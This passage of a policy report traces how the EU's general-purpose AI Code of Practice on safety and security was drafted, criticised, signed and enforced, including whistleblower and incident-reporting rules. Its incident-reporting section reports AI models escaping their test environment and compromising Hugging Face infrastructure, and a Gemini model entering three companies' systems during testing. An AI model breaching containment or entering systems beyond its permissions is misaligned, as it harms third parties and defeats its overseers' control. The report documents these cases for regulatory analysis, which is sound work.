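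The chairs decided that a provider needed outside assessors for a risk only if it could not show that its model added nothing to the risk from models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to do the assessment itself. If it searched in good faith and found nobody qualified, it could rely on its own assessment and explain why. In response to fears that outside assessment would amount to prior approval, the chairs stressed that the results were due only at deployment and that a provider could disagree with the assessors' recommendations. They also made clear in Commitment 13 that a company had to disclose whether it gave governments or other outsiders a say in its release decisions, but did not have to give them one.

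In the third draft, the rule became Commitment II.11. The Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed changes that made it harder for providers to exempt themselves. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, criticised parts of the draft as going beyond the AI Act or being "inconsistent with ecosystem readiness". This criticism was general, but it resembles the providers' earlier objection about the shortage of assessors.

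In the final version of the chapter, Appendix 3.5 covers external testing before release, as part of the rules for model evaluations under Commitment 3. Outside evaluators must test the model in addition to the provider's own staff, unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that meets the chapter's conditions. The provider is also exempt if it cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days.

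| | Second draft, Commitment 16 | Final chapter, Appendix 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders do before release | relevant parts of the risk assessment | model evaluations |
| Exception for similar models | evidence of no additional risk; a match on which most AI safety researchers would agree counts | no materially different risk scenario, benchmark scores no higher apart from minor differences, and no known change that materially raises the risk |
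| Lack of in-house expertise | triggers external assessment | no separate trigger |
| No qualified evaluator found | rely on internal assessment and justify it | count the missing evaluation as added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable |

The change made the rules stricter in some ways and looser in another. The exception for similar models now has more concrete tests, and a provider that finds no evaluator has to take the gap into account in its risk decision as well as explain it in its report. But the external work required before release now covers only model evaluations, rather than the risk assessment more generally.

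Testing after release moved to Measure 3.5, which covers monitoring models on the market. Providers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released versions and to the versions with the fewest safety mitigations, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. Providers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. They can normally delay publication of findings by no more than 30 business days. An indicator in the second draft had allowed for a 60-day notification period.

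These changes moved most of a governance rule into the risk assessment process, where its results are used. They did not resolve the providers' practical objection that qualified evaluators were scarce. The chapter requires evaluators to have expertise in the risk, technical skill and adequate information security. Evaluators with any financial, operational or management dependence on the provider do not count as independent. The AI Office took up the same questions at a workshop and presented a report on it, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

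## Gaps, criticism and the chapter in use

The nine drafters were proud of the chapter but doubted that the Commission was ready to apply it. In their joint statement of July 2025, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces above the chapter's text, they called it "the best framework of its kind in the world" and a possible starting point for global standards. They offered no comparison to support this, and most of the statement is about what the Commission still had to do.

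The Ada Lovelace Institute had been less enthusiastic about the third draft. Its director, Gaia Marcus, said the text largely drew on what companies were already doing or had promised under international agreements. She considered it a useful compliance tool for now, but not a way of "robustly raising the bar". The two views are compatible, since a framework can be better than the alternatives and still require little more of the leading companies than they already do.

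### What the drafters asked of the Commission

The drafters' longest request on the AI Act itself was about the compute threshold, which could undermine their assumption of 5 to 15 providers. The standard for systemic risk rises as the leading models improve, while the threshold stays at 10^25 operations. If the leading models took 10^27 operations to train, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 would have used a fiftieth of that, yet the law would still presume it had high-impact capabilities unless its provider contested this.

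The drafters seem to have grown more worried over time. In the third draft, which the European Commission published in March 2025, the chairs wrote that information from the AI Office seemed to confirm their assumption. Marcus cited the research group Epoch AI's count of around 25 covered models at that time. By July, the drafters were asking for the threshold to change and stressing that they had "clearly and repeatedly" told the AI Office about their assumption.

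The drafters suggested changing the threshold and giving providers a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption it creates. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, a favourable assessment, points out that the threshold can change as the technology evolves. The drafters agreed, but they wanted the Commission to use its power to change it.

They also wanted regular reviews of the chapter, for example every two years, so that providers could plan ahead. The reviews would involve independent experts but could be lighter than the original nine-month process. In very rare cases, an emergency update could take effect immediately. That is hard to reconcile with a voluntary code because, according to the third draft's preamble, Signatories would still need to sign any update. An emergency change could bind them at once only if they had agreed to that in advance.

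The drafters asked for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 to implement the Act as a whole, figures they credited to a group of AI experts. A coalition that wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had also called for 100 staff in the safety unit, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code*. The drafters cited the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) as a model because it had its own head-hunters, paid technical staff far more than government usually does and hired quickly.

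They based their request for a foresight unit on what they had seen firsthand. They praised the Office's staff but said urgent deadlines took up all their time, so it was "nobody's job" to follow frontier developments and work out what they meant for the Office. They wanted a separate unit for this, staffed by people with a strong technical record.

### How whistleblower protection shrank

The drafters also asked the Commission for better protection of whistleblowers, whose protections in the drafters' own text had weakened with each version. The Future of Life Institute points out in a guide to whistleblowing under the Act that employees can see problems that outsiders cannot.

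| | Second draft | Third draft | Final chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the text | Commitment 18 | Commitment II.13 | examples under Measure 8.3 |
| Internal reporting channels | required of companies with more than 50 employees | not in the Commitment | active use is a sign of a healthy risk culture |
| Retaliation | the same companies must protect whistleblowers | companies promise not to retaliate against workers who inform the authorities | not retaliating is a sign of a healthy risk culture |
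| Information for staff | about an AI Office mailbox, if there is one | the same, at least once a year | a yearly reminder of the company's own policy is a sign of a healthy risk culture |

The second draft, which the European Commission published in December 2024, went into the most detail. A company had to let staff report in writing or orally, put an impartial person or department in charge, acknowledge each report within seven days and respond to its substance within three months. The draft also listed six performance indicators that went further, with examples including anonymous hotlines and yearly awareness campaigns.

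The third draft kept only a ban on retaliation and the yearly notice about the mailbox. Marcus said the protections had been "seemingly stripped back". The final text describes retaliation more fully, mentioning legal action, negative evaluations and hostile working conditions. But it places the ban in a list of "examples of indicators" joined by "and/or". A Signatory promises to promote a healthy risk culture, and not retaliating is one way to show that it does.

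There were legal arguments for cutting the whistleblower rule. Article 87 of the AI Act already applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act, and the second draft mostly repeated the Directive's main duties at stakeholders' request. A voluntary code cannot change a directive, and this Code was supposed to explain Articles 53 and 55. The final recitals state that Measure 8.3 does not affect obligations under the Directive.

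The case for keeping it rested on gaps in that law. Model providers' duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Directive's protection against retaliation did not automatically cover reports of AI Act breaches until 2 August 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. During that year, existing EU law protected whistleblowers only in certain cases, such as those involving product safety or privacy. Another gap is that the Directive is about infringements, and an engineer might discover a dangerous capability before the company has broken any rule. The third draft and the final text are both wider than the Directive because they cover information about systemic risks.

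In their statement, the drafters referred to "the limitations of current legal protections" and asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated reporting channel. They asked that it allow anonymous communication and give whistleblowers the same rights as national channels do, including response deadlines and clear rules on trade secrets and going public.

The Commission has since launched an encrypted, confidential reporting tool, which meets part of this request. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* reports that Karl Koch, founder of the AI Whistleblower Initiative, compared it to practice in the United States, where regulators accept tips from abroad but have little power to protect the people who send them. The EU could have the same problem, because many of the people who work on the most advanced models are in the United States.

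### Complaints about the drafting

In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, said technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting and had weakened the rules on advanced AI. Cynthia Kroet reported for Euronews that the groups based this on interviews and lobby papers. The US Mission to the EU had also written to the Commission objecting to the Code.

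The clearest difference in access was that providers had separate workshops. The chairs openly listed these among the key features of the process in the third draft, where they wrote that they were trying to make their work "as transparent and accessible to stakeholders as possible". They had also planned a workshop for civil society in the last round. The Commission still describes the Code as the work of independent experts in a multi-stakeholder process.

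The chairs' notes on the second draft show that providers got some rules relaxed. Providers had objected that publishing Model Reports was too burdensome and went beyond the Act, so the chairs allowed them to remove sensitive commercial information or to publish the model cards they already issue with new models. Providers also feared needing prior approval, so the chairs made the reports to the AI Office due only at release.

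The workshops may not have caused these changes, since providers could make the same points in writing. The industry also did not get everything it wanted. Twelve associations from Europe's digital sector still found the reporting duties too cumbersome and called the third draft "an encouraging - but still insufficient - step in the right direction", according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*.

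Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act raised the opposite objection. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that seven of them wrote to Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen in March 2025, alarmed that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary".

Civil society organisations made a similar complaint in a joint letter published by CDT (2025). They argued that the draft departed from the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which recognises that general-purpose models can create risks to fundamental rights. The argument was awkward for the drafters because one of them, Daniel Privitera, had been the report's lead writer. CAIDP, which took part in Working Groups 2 and 4, also said that the draft was moving away from the spirit of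 the Act.

Less than eight weeks before the Act's deadline, the chairs themselves wrote that they needed more time for consultation and deliberation, "both externally and internally".

Some critics were more positive about the final text. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, said that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. He added that providers had "obtained important concessions" and so had no excuse for not upholding the Code, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, Bruna Martins dos Santos of the human rights organisation WITNESS called the result more balanced than the earlier drafts but still thought that it put private-sector interests first. These objections were about whose comments the drafters had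 followed, not about three groups writing one chapter.

### Signatures and enforcement

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code, according to the European Commission's list. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. The number of signatures is a poor measure of how many companies the Safety and Security chapter affects, because a company can sign the Code without having a model that poses systemic risk.

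Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Companies can sign the Code's chapters separately, but xAI could not have accepted the rules on risk assessment without those on governance, because the work of all three groups is in the same chapter.

The Signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission could not enforce the duties for the first year, until 2 August 2026, to give providers time to work with the AI Office. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures.

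In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) doubts that these powers are enough. A provider has to justify its criteria for acceptable risk, but it also has considerable freedom to decide what counts as an adequate justification. She cites OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, in which OpenAI counted the model's refusal of a dangerous task as success at the task, on the assumption that the model could have done it. This may overstate the model's abilities, but the opposite choice could miss a real danger. Martino Lena finds the decision defensible, but objects that OpenAI's document does not identify it as a value judgement. She proposes that the next version of the Code include a public list, kept by the AI Office, of the points at which providers have to make such choices.

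In an open letter to EU leaders, a coalition of civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament argued that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results itself, which would require the kind of technical staff the drafters had asked for.

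### Incident reporting after the Hugging Face breach

The first big test of the rules on serious incidents came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Under Measure 9.3, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm. A provider has two days if its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. The measure includes cybersecurity breaches even though the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention them. That definition covers death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure,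 breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment.

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, concludes that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) notes that California officials considered the same incident below their state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

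In a second case, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in September that OpenAI had not formally reported a security incident known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a provider has to report it.

GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting in the EU and the US to near misses, and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The first draft of the chapter mentioned near misses in one part of the reporting rule but not in another. The chairs resolved this in the second draft by only encouraging providers to report them. The final text asks for data on near misses only as part of a report on an actual serious incident, if the two are likely to be connected. Commitment 9 therefore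 does not require providers to report a near miss on its own. GovAI also wants independent investigations of the most serious cases, which the EU rules do not require.

Other companies besides OpenAI had such problems. Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, and Anthropic had reported similar incidents. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the EU maintained its rules were sufficient, while legal experts questioned how far its powers reached. By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what they had changed as a result.

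### Who is responsible inside a company

The European Commission's study of Commitment 8, published on 28 October 2026, concentrates on Measure 8.1, which most needs clarification. Under it, a company must divide four responsibilities (oversight, management, monitoring and assurance) among up to five levels, from the board to outside auditors, "as suitable" for its structure. The Measure also describes one arrangement presumed sufficient, but only "as appropriate" for the risks involved.

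The study interprets the Measure based on its wording, legal context and purpose, and compares it with best practice in other safety-critical industries. It ends with priorities for all three Measures under Commitment 8 and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

Some of the vagueness was deliberate. In a note on the second draft, the chairs said they had adapted the rule to different kinds of company, including those without a separate board and executive, at stakeholders' request. They took the term "management body" from established usage, citing the EU's Digital Services Act. The flexibility spared companies from reorganising to fit the Code, but they had to work out which arrangements would satisfy the AI Office. The joint drafting probably did not cause this problem, since the allocation of responsibility had been in Working Group 4's remit since the first draft.
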